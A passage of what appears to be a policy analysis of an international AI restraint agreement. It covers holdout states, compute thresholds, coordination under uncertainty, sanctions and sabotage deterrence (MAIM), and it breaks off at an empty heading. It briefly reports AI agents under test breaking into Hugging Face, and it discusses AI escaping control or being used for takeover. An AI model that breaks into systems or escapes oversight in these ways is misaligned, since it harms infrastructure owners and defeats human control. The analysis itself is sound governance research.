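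Amodei built a plan around this constraint in September 2026. He wants AI companies to admit outside evaluators, then democracies to coordinate on a slower pace and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. But Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. If they slowed down more, he fears that China would take the lead and then either lose control of its AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily.

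If the leading companies slow down and their rivals don't, the total delay by the time the rivals catch up equals the original lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after a year, when the American companies are six months behind where they would have been. A sharper slowdown would only make the rivals catch up sooner, and a gentler one later, with the same total delay.

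Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. If they are right, democracies can't get Amodei's extra year or two unless their lead grows or China slows down too.

Some critics think any slowdown is too much. Leavy (2026) took this view in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, within days of the essay. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. That estimate is a good answer to objections to safety testing, but it does little to defend the bargain, because members would stop building general AI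 above the limit altogether, and outsiders who kept building would eventually close a lead of any size.

A follower may not continue at full speed while the leader pauses. *America First*, an online essay, suggests that if foreign laboratories' progress depends heavily on what American companies release, slowing those releases slows everyone. If half of a follower's pace comes from the leader's progress, a six-month lead allows a delay of 12 months instead of six. The essay concedes that this is speculation and that nobody has measured how much of a foreign model's ability comes from American ones. Copying through a model's answers suggests that the share is above zero, but a follower that does most of its own research would still gain on a paused leader at nearly full speed.

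Bauschard objects to the idea of a single lead. A country could be ahead on test scores and behind in factories, drones or cyberdefence, and he asks which of these would let it dominate another country, by how much, and for how long. He accepts that China would gain a serious advantage from a system whose cyberattacks American defences couldn't stop, but not from a slightly better score on a general test. Like Katzke and Futerman, he warns that a very large American lead could provoke China to act first, for instance against Taiwan.

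His first point suggests that members may be able to let a holdout get ahead in general AI for some time if their verified systems are good enough at the few tasks where falling behind would be fatal. The lead that matters is then in defending networks, detecting new pathogens or stopping drones, and a coalition can try to keep that lead while accepting restraint elsewhere.

### Stronger defences

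Better defences raise the danger threshold, because an AI must be more capable to cause the same harm. An AI that could bring down today's power grids, for example, might do little damage to grids that run on software without the usual flaws. If better defences mean that causing a catastrophe requires a system that takes ten times as much compute to train, they have the same effect as taking away nine-tenths of a holdout's chips. For a holdout with 10,000 chips and threefold yearly gains, the time to the threshold rises from 2.1 years to 4.1.

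This would probably help soonest in cybersecurity. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei thinks that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents misbehaving in a similar way might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, the threshold for this kind of harm is close to what leading laboratories can already build. But people can raise that threshold by repairing software before such agents appear.

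Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough on their own. They think attackers may keep a lasting advantage in some areas, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, there may be a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet repaired. Scher and colleagues also expect superintelligence to enable kinds of attack that no one has prepared for.

An attacker, or an AI that has escaped control, can choose the easiest route, so the danger threshold depends on the weakest defence against any catastrophic attack. Making software ten times harder to attack does not help if a holdout's AI can design a pathogen as easily as before. A coalition would have to improve defences against several kinds of attack at about the same pace, and some of those defences, such as screening DNA orders, depend on the least careful country.

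Barrett points out in *Cross-Cutting Issues* that no country can count on all the others to prevent a bioterrorist attack, so each has a reason to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by storing vaccines. ARIA's turn from an international gatekeeper towards resilience and secure software follows much the same reasoning. This shift is a sensible hedge for a government that doubts the bargain will hold, but it could leave the bargain short of money and attention, and defences only delay a breach by a holdout's system.

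### Many small holdouts

Several weak holdouts can be more or less dangerous than one of the same total size, depending on what they do with their chips. If 20 holdouts with 5,000 chips each work alone, and efficiency grows threefold a year, each needs about 2.7 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If they could pool their chips in one place, they would need less than seven months, so keeping them apart delays them by about two years.

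But 20 separate projects also mean 20 separate decisions about whether to take the risk. This leads to what philosophers call the *unilateralist's curse*. When each member of a group can act alone, the action happens even if only the most optimistic member thinks it is a good idea. The group will therefore act too often, even if everyone means well and is right most of the time.

Suppose building a certain system would be a disaster, and each holdout able to build it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one holdout, the chance of disaster is 5%. With 20 holdouts that judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

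Real governments read the same research and talk to one another, so their mistakes would not be independent. If they all made the same mistake, 20 holdouts would be no worse than one. The risk from 20 holdouts is presumably somewhere between 5% and 64%. That range is too wide to be very useful, but it is clear enough that more holdouts mean more risk. Competition among holdouts would add to the danger, as it does in the race models. Sharing evidence with holdouts, even hostile ones, might help by making the most optimistic of them less optimistic.

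Holdouts below the threshold can also help others cross it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that members would secretly move forbidden research to states outside the bargain, and that researchers would follow. It adds that firms outside, free of the cost of complying, could undercut firms inside, which would then lobby their own governments to leave. A state with no chips of its own might do more harm in these ways than by running its own projects.

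### When nobody knows where the threshold is

People don't know the danger threshold, which makes all of this harder to act on. Experiments suggest that this uncertainty by itself makes cooperation harder.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, a catastrophe cost every player €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay within a range around 150, and a computer picked the exact number after they had decided.

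The theory behind the experiment predicts a sharp break. Suppose the others have bought enough to make the group completely safe, provided that you do your part. Holding back one expensive chip saves you €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of *W* chips, it also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/*W*, which costs you €15/*W* on average. You do your part as long as

15/*W* ≥ 0.95

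so cooperation can hold if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, and should collapse if it is wider.

That is close to what happened:

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the bottom three rows, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, and that was 7%. Players made their pledges before buying, so they could see what the others intended, but they stopped keeping their pledges as the threshold became vaguer.

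An earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), found that groups still cooperated when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but that uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it reduced cooperation. An AI coalition faces both kinds of uncertainty. The students gave up when the range for the threshold was about 7% either side of the middle, while a reasonable range for the AI danger threshold covers several powers of ten.

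In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning could fix this, using 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player lost 90% of their remaining money if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. In three of the four versions, players at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning improved cooperation, and not reliably.

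An AI accident might serve as a warning of this kind, and Amodei treats the Hugging Face incident as one. People learned from it that the danger was nearer than many had thought, but they couldn't use it to place the danger within 10% of a specific number of operations. Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

These results, which look bad for the bargain, depend on the size of the stakes. In the inequality for joining, 1/*W* is *r*, the risk that an actor's own refusal adds, and €15 is *D*, its loss in a catastrophe. If the loss had been €1,500, cooperation could in theory have survived a range 100 times as wide. A government that thinks it could lose everything might therefore accept restraint despite great uncertainty about the threshold. But the students knew exactly what they stood to lose, whereas a sceptical government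 could argue both that *D* is small and that the threshold is far away.

A legal limit, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, gives members a definite target. It can't fully replace a known danger threshold, because a state can go slightly over it without disaster. Fear of catastrophe holds a coalition together when members know where the danger threshold is. When they don't, Barrett and Dannenberg conclude, an agreement needs penalties of its own, like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

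### Estimates for each kind of holdout

The table shows how long each kind of holdout would need if the threshold is 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and if it is 100 times higher. The threshold could be higher because dangerous AI is harder to build than people fear or because defences have improved. The ranges cover yearly efficiency gains from tenfold down to twofold. The chip counts are round guesses based on the shares above.

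| Holdout | Chips in one project | Threshold at 10<sup>27</sup> | Threshold at 10<sup>29</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading power, or one of the largest cloud companies | 1,000,000 | About 4 weeks | 1.3 to 2.7 years |
| Middle power with chips | 100,000 | 5 to 8 months | 2.3 to 5.8 years |
| Haven with imported chips, or a smaller firm | 10,000 | 1.3 to 2.7 years | 3.3 to 9.1 years |
| Small state cut off from new chips | 1,000 | 2.3 to 5.8 years | 4.3 to 12.4 years |

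The first row is the most certain. The United States and China are each pivotal holdouts under almost any assumption, because even if the threshold is off by a factor of a hundred, each is less than three years from reaching it. On hardware alone, the same is true of the largest cloud companies, although their governments could stop them.

A middle power with 100,000 good chips could probably also break the bargain alone, though this is less certain. This could take months or several years, depending mostly on the threshold. It would also need people who can run a training project of this size, which very few teams have done. Finding them could easily add a year or two, long enough for a coalition to respond if it notices.

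For havens and small states, the estimates are little better than guesses. They extrapolate efficiency trends over many years, and those trends come from a world of large laboratories that learn from one another. Even so, every time in the table is shorter than the nearly 15 years that Dalrymple thought members might accept restraint. A coalition that wants to last that long can't rely on holdouts having few chips.

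The bargain would also have to slow the research that lets developers do more with the same chips. If efficiency grew by only 10% a year, the lowest figure in Ho's collection, a holdout with 1,000 chips would need about 22 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and one with 10,000 would need about six.

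## Detecting, penalizing and stopping a holdout

To stop a dangerous holdout before it reaches the danger threshold, a coalition must notice the project, work out who is behind it, agree on a response and carry it out. Most of these steps are harder against a holdout state than against a defector, because the holdout has broken no promise.

### Noticing the project

A holdout might build a data centre openly, because it never agreed to restraint and has a reason for secrecy mainly if it expects punishment. The coalition would then know that the site exists, but not what is running there or how close the project is to the threshold.

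Governments can look for undeclared sites using satellite images, sales records, and information from suppliers and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining this evidence with inspections of suspect sites, which a holdout can refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, concluded that outsiders can find most very large data centres, but their chances drop sharply as sites get smaller. They relied on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

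For now, the coalition has the advantage, because a project with enough chips to reach the threshold within months is hard to hide, and one small enough to escape notice would probably need years. This advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient, because a smaller site can then do the same work.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, doubt that anyone could monitor AI the way inspectors monitor nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. Checking an AI system, they argue, would require deep access to models, data and code, which competing states are unlikely to grant. Their objection is strong for assessing how capable a project has become, but weaker for detecting a large data centre, which outsiders can often do without anyone's permission.

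### When a threat deters

In a repeated game, the same players meet again and again, so they can punish tomorrow what someone does today. The threat of punishment deters a project if the holdout would gain less before the punishment starts than it expects to lose afterwards:

*g*τ < *sK*

Here *g* is the holdout's monthly gain from its project, τ is the number of months before the coalition's response takes effect, *s* is the probability that the coalition punishes the holdout, and *K* is the holdout's loss if punished. The expected punishment, *sK*, is the *P* in the inequality for joining, so weak enforcement also reduces the incentive to join.

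Suppose a holdout gains 0.5 a month and the coalition takes a year to respond, so the holdout gains 6. If it faces a 50% chance of losing 20 to punishment, its expected loss is 10, which is more than it gains. The project would be worthwhile for the holdout if the response took more than 20 months, or if the chance of punishment fell below 30%.

That chance can easily be too low, because punishment requires every step to succeed. If noticing, attributing, agreeing and acting each have an 80% chance of success, *s* is 41% and the threat still works in this example. At 70% each, *s* falls to 24% and the threat fails.

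All of this assumes that the coalition will still be able to punish the holdout later. If the project gives the holdout a decisive advantage first, nobody can. Let *w* be the probability that this happens before the response takes effect, and *V* the value of the advantage. The condition becomes

*g*τ + *wV* < (1 − *w*)*sK*

With *V* at 50 and the other numbers as before, the threat fails once *w* passes about 7%. As *w* approaches 1, the right side approaches zero however large *K* is, so harsher penalties no longer help. The coalition then has to respond faster or slow the project down.

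The coalition may have little time to stop a holdout. By these estimates, a project with a million chips might take about four weeks, which is less time than most governments need to agree on sanctions. One with 100,000 chips might take five to eight months, which might be long enough if the coalition had settled its response in advance.

### Working out who is responsible

A data centre's location shows which state hosts it, but not necessarily who is running the project. A foreign firm may be renting the chips. If the coalition punishes only the host state, the firm can rent chips elsewhere.

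The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers projects spread across several countries. If a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each member state involved is responsible for stopping its own part. But the rule doesn't bind a state that never joined. The coalition would have to judge whether that state's government ordered the project, tolerated it or didn't know about it, because the right response differs in each case.

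Wrongly identifying a holdout could be disastrous. Iraq dismantled its programmes for weapons of mass destruction after the 1991 Gulf War, but the United States overthrew its government in 2003, largely in the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active. An AI project would leave less physical evidence than a weapons factory, and the coalition would have less time to investigate.

### Agreeing on a response

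Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries should agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which work to slow or stop when they appear. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice. Agreeing on these signs in advance would also help against a holdout, because members would not have to argue about what counts as dangerous while the holdout's project was running.

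The draft agreement sets short deadlines for its own members. A member accused by another has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. It has to open the site within 24 hours if the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, calls for an inspection. Either country can block the inspection by withholding its approval.

Under the draft, any member with credible evidence may take necessary and proportionate "protective actions" against an outsider without waiting for a joint decision. The member must state publicly, as soon as security permits, what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other members agree not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Letting members act alone shortens τ, but it also gives each of them a possible excuse for attacking an enemy. Since the council acts by consensus, the United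 States and China could presumably each block a ruling against itself.

Members also have to decide who pays to stop a holdout. Suppose stopping one is worth 1 to each of 20 members and costs 10 in total. If they share the cost equally, each pays 0.5 for a benefit of 1. But a member gets the same benefit for nothing if the other 19 do the job, and would lose 9 by doing it alone, so each has a reason to free-ride on the punishment of free-riders.

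The MIRI Technical Governance Team says that monitoring costs most at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to watch them, and that small countries may stay out to avoid the expense. The team expects the United States, China and other large economies to do most of the early work. A very large member may gain enough from enforcement to pay for it alone, but the coalition then depends on that member's domestic politics.

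### How the draft agreement treats outsiders

The draft agreement starts with inducements. Members may keep large numbers of AI chips if they accept supervision, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team would also give them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Poorer members would get technical help and bear a smaller share of the costs. This offers less than the bargain does because it consists mostly of existing AI and supervised computing power rather than new verified systems.

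Outsiders would find it very hard to buy chips. Members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to anyone else. They would restrict sales of chipmaking machines more tightly, even among themselves, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

The draft would still let outsiders rent chips inside member states under supervision. Scher and colleagues say the coalition could ban these rentals too, and could cut outsiders off from members' AI models. Allowing rentals gives holdouts some of the benefit reserved for members, but it also lets the coalition see what they are doing with the chips.

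The MIRI Technical Governance Team also wants members to ban imports of AI services from outside the coalition, so that outside firms can't undercut members' firms. Members are likely to impose the ban because it protects their companies, much as Nordhaus's tariff raises the income of the countries that impose it.

Members would also have a duty not to assist banned research anywhere by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to continue banned work. It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet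 nuclear scientists in peaceful work, is a precedent.

If a project continues anyway, members would escalate, normally starting with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. They could then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips in transit or, as a last resort, destroy AI hardware by military force.

A member must give 12 months' notice before leaving and either hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. This makes leaving unattractive, but it may also discourage joining. A doubtful government with a large stock of chips could keep them by never signing, but would lose them if it signed and later withdrew.

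The MIRI Technical Governance Team concludes that refusing would be a "visible, difficult, losing bet". That is plausible for most countries if the coalition includes the United States, China and the allies that control the chip supply chain, but much less plausible if either the United States or China stays out.

### The record of sanctions

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence on whether economic penalties stop a state from building something dangerous. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), political scientist Nicholas Miller studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He found that, since the late 1970s, American sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them.

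The successes of sanctions are mostly hidden, because a threat that deters a government doesn't have to be carried out. Suppose ten governments are tempted to build a bomb, and eight of them depend heavily on the United States. If the threat of sanctions deters those eight, only the two least vulnerable go ahead, and sanctions then fail to stop them. An observer who counts only imposed sanctions would find two failures and no successes, even though the threat worked in eight of the ten cases.

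The timing fits this explanation. In the 1970s, the US Congress began to pass laws that required penalties, which made the threat more credible. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had done so since. ISSF, a forum for security scholars, published a roundtable on Miller's later book in which reviewers found the evidence on sanctions convincing.

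But states that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, so they have less need for nuclear weapons. Alliances may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of sanctions, although the threat of losing that protection is also a penalty.

South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions to the rule that sanctions come too late, since both gave up nuclear weapons programmes they had already started. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, argues from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of being sanctioned.

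These findings suggest that penalties could sway a middle power that imports its chips and relies on a member for its defence. They are less likely to sway states and firms that already build general AI, because the bargain asks them to stop an existing programme, and sanctions have been least successful at that. A coalition should therefore announce its penalties early, before more governments invest heavily in AI of their own.

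### States outside the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with 191 members, is one of the most widely joined arms agreements. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and each acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed that it has them. North Korea joined the treaty, withdrew, and then tested a bomb in 2006, so it was a defector rather than a holdout.

Penalties for staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tended to fade. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both, then lifted most of them in 2001 when it wanted their help after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, exempted India from its main restrictions on civil nuclear trade. India thus got much of the benefit reserved for treaty members without joining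 or giving up its weapons.

This makes *K* in the condition for deterrence smaller than it first appears. A government that expects sanctions to last three years will fear them much less than one that expects them to last for decades. A holdout that matters to the coalition for other reasons, such as its military position or its market, has good reason to expect the coalition to lift sanctions early.

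The nuclear treaty survived these failures, but a single one might end an AI coalition. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one outsider building superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

The four states would also be hard to coerce over AI. All of them can threaten nuclear retaliation, so a coalition would think very carefully before attacking a data centre in any of them.

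### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, relies on its members and their banks to punish outsiders. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Its members tell their banks to take extra care with customers and payments from those countries and, in the worst cases, to restrict business with them. Banks comply because their regulators can fine them.

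This approach is well suited to havens, which make money by serving foreigners. Nauru, a tiny Pacific state, used to license banks that existed only on paper. The FATF listed it in 2000 and called for countermeasures in late 2001. Nauru abolished those banks, and the FATF took it off the list in 2005. An AI coalition could publish a list of havens and require banks, chip sellers and cloud companies to avoid projects registered there.

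Blacklisting has done much less to change the behavior of states that are already isolated. North Korea and Iran have each spent more than a decade on the FATF's strictest list. Miller found the same pattern with sanctions, and a state cut off from world finance would also have little to lose from an AI blacklist.

### Believable promises to stop

A threat also fails if the target expects punishment whatever it does. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that the coalition punishes a state even if it gives up its project. The effective deterrent is (*s* − *s*<sub>0</sub>)*K* instead of *sK*. In the example above, the expected punishment of 10 exceeded the gain of 6. If the state expects a 30% chance of punishment even after it complies, the effective deterrent falls to 4, which is less than the gain, so the state continues its project.

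Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States has damaged its own threats in this way. Sanctions on Iraq continued after it dismantled its programmes. North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years under a 1994 deal, but the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, and North Korea began enriching uranium in secret. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances. Eight years later, the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although the evidence showed Iran was complying.

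Miller recommends making relief prompt and substantial, and involving Congress earlier so that the next president is less likely to abandon a deal. He would also settle the nuclear question without waiting for a country to change its behaviour on everything else. For AI, this might mean restoring chip sales soon after a holdout accepts restraint, even if disputes with it over trade or human rights continue, though many members would find that hard to accept.

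### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best-known plan for stopping AI projects by force does not need a coalition. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

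The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that frontier projects are vulnerable to all of this because they need enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

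Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM works mainly by making a project fail rather than by punishing it afterwards. In principle, this solves the problem of a holdout that wins before anyone can punish it, because an early enough attack keeps *w* low. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

One objection is that the threat of sabotage may be too weak to deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, who argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. On this view, the state loses little by trying except the money it spends, and it might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can still be useful, because a state that expects it has to spend heavily on protection and may choose less risky methods.

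MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Doing the forbidden thing must require crossing a "red line". The deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly, and must have the ability and will to act. The threatened penalty must outweigh the target's gain, and the target must respond to incentives. MIRI finds that the plan's biggest weakness is its red line.

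Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at AI that does AI research fully autonomously, which they call an "intelligence recursion". MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a rival could approach the line in many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Those steps are difficult to see from abroad. A state could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but it would need the information from those inspections to know when to make the threat.

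Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no country has taken down the American power grid. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But a laboratory's progress in automating its own research may be less obvious than a power cut.

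MIRI also doubts that sabotage does more than delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly came from the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, but MIRI puts the damage at only about 11% of those it could have reached. The estimates for AI holdouts point the same way. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a holdout with 10,000 chips needs about 2.1 years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If it loses some of those chips at the start and can't replace them, the delay is surprisingly short:

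| Share of chips lost | Added delay |
|---|---|
| 11% | About 5 weeks |
| 50% | About 7 months |
| 90% | About 2 years |

A coalition that attacked a holdout would have to repeat its attacks or also stop the holdout's research. Iran is a discouraging precedent. After years of sabotage and sanctions against Iran, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and by the following February both were at war with it.

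*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Better protection could therefore make the standoff less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a missile strike may be the only threat left, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

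MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to detect than a model's abilities, and an attack at that stage would come long before the project could win. The draft agreement takes this approach, which means forbidding or supervising many projects that would have been harmless. An early red line seems the better choice against a middle power or a haven that has to import its chips.

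### Inspections that reveal targets

A coalition can't check whether a state is complying without learning things that would help it attack that state. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. In many cases no such level of monitoring exists, so states keep arming although both sides would be better off if they stopped.

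This problem is acute in the draft agreement. It requires members to register the locations of their large chip clusters, and to move their chips to fewer sites if there are too many sites to monitor. Scher and colleagues say openly that this would make the chips easier to disable if a member broke the agreement. A government that distrusts the coalition could reasonably see the register as a list of targets, and may refuse to join out of fear even if its refusal looks like ambition.

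The problem is smaller if inspectors can check what chips are doing without learning much else. The draft allows for more automated checks and less access by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Chips that report their own use could also help, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions may need two to five more years of development. Even then, a state would have to trust the chips, most of which American companies design.

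### When coercion backfires

Threats give a holdout a reason to hurry. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a state might dash for superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before others stop it. Members that have kept their own hardware and aren't sure they can stop the holdout may then abandon restraint and join the race. A weak response can therefore be worse than none, because it alarms the holdout without slowing it much.

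Force can also start a war that does more harm than the strike prevents. Suppose a catastrophe would do the coalition 100 units of harm, and a strike would reduce the risk of one from 10% to 4%. The strike would then prevent 6 units of expected harm. If it carries a 10% chance of a war that does 50 units of harm, the expected harm from war is 5 units, and the coalition might go ahead. If the holdout has nuclear weapons and the war would do 80 units of harm, the expected harm is 8 units, and the coalition should not strike. The holdout can do the same calculation, so it knows when a threat to strike is not credible.

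The attack could also come from outside the coalition. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A coalition that shuts such a country out and then pulls far ahead of it could put it in that position.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explore how the United States could reduce this danger if it developed very powerful AI first. They use "restraint" to mean choosing not to threaten other countries' survival with such AI, rather than choosing not to build it. Other governments would be hard to convince, because the United States might keep its promise only while it needed their cooperation, and its leaders or their intentions could change.

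Public pledges are weak evidence that a state will keep its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other states usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but they can do so only if they still have some power by then. Threats against a holdout are weak for the same reason if the holdout can win before anyone carries them out.

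Patell and Guest put more hope in measures that would make such an attack difficult or impossible, though some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They also point out that reassurance need not be perfect. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain that advantage, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. It may also expect to catch up eventually. If so, a moderate increase in trust could be enough to prevent a war.

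The bargain offers holdouts stronger reassurance because its members give up the most dangerous systems altogether. But a holdout would still worry that members might cheat or use verified AI to build better weapons. Members could invite the holdout's inspectors into their own data centres, but they would then have to accept the same risk of exposing targets that they ask others to take.

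## When the holdout is a leading power or has another supplier

Shutting a state out of a coalition hurts it only if it can't get the same goods elsewhere. A leading power can make them at home, so it loses little by staying out and can demand concessions for joining. A weaker state may be able to get them from a rival of the coalition, and will prefer whichever supplier asks for less restraint.

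### What a pivotal state can charge

Suppose nine states are ready to accept restraint, but stabilization is impossible without a tenth, a leading power. If all ten accept, stabilization is worth 10 to each of them. If the leading power refuses, the others' restraint achieves nothing. Restraint costs each of the nine 3, so a full agreement would gain them 7 each, or 63 in total. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier examples.)

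The leading power already builds AI about as good as the coalition's, so the exclusive benefit is worth only 1 to it. It would lose 4 through restraint and give up a chance of a decisive lead that it values at 12. Joining would leave it 5 worse off (10 + 1 − 4 − 12 = −5). The nine could easily make up that loss, but the leading power knows its signature is worth 63 to them, so it has no reason to accept only 5. If the two sides split the net gain of 58 evenly, the nine pay 34.

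The leading power can demand nearly as large a payment even when it needs no compensation for joining. If it values the lead at 5 instead of 12, joining leaves it 2 better off, but it can still refuse to sign until the others pay. An even split then gives a payment of 30.5. The payment depends mostly on how much the others need the leading power to sign, and only slightly on what it loses by signing.

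The payment rises further if the nine go first. Suppose each has already spent 2 of its 3 on restraint, by scrapping systems and building inspection sites, and can't get that back. Each now gains 9 if the leading power joins, because it has only 1 left to spend. With an even split of the gain, the payment rises from 34 to 43. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*, in which one party invests before the terms are settled and the other uses that investment to demand better terms.

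Agreement is harder to reach with two pivotal powers than with one. If each demanded 34, the nine would have to pay 68 for something worth 63 to them, and the agreement would fail even though paying each power 5 would have covered its losses.

The coalition also has to guess how much the leading power needs. Suppose the nine think it equally likely to need 5 or 40. An offer of 40 always succeeds and leaves them 23. An offer of 5 leaves them 58 but works only half the time, so it is worth 29 on average. A deal that suits everyone exists in both cases, but the nine do better on average with the low offer, which risks losing that deal. If the leading power values its lead at more than 70, it isn't bluffing, and any offer that would bring it in would lose the nine more than they gain.

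Russia was once in this position under the Kyoto Protocol, which could take effect only after countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions had ratified it. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia, which accounted for about 17%. Russia's target cost it almost nothing because its emissions had collapsed along with its economy in the 1990s, but it still held out until late 2004. By then it had obtained a larger allowance for its forests, and the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

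The European Union could meet that demand without damaging the protocol. A leading AI power has plenty of money and would probably ask for privileges instead, such as a looser limit, a veto, or the right to keep what it has already built. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement would give the United States and China a veto over inspections. A veto slows a coalition down, but exempting a pivotal power from the AI limit would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

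### Ways to lower the price

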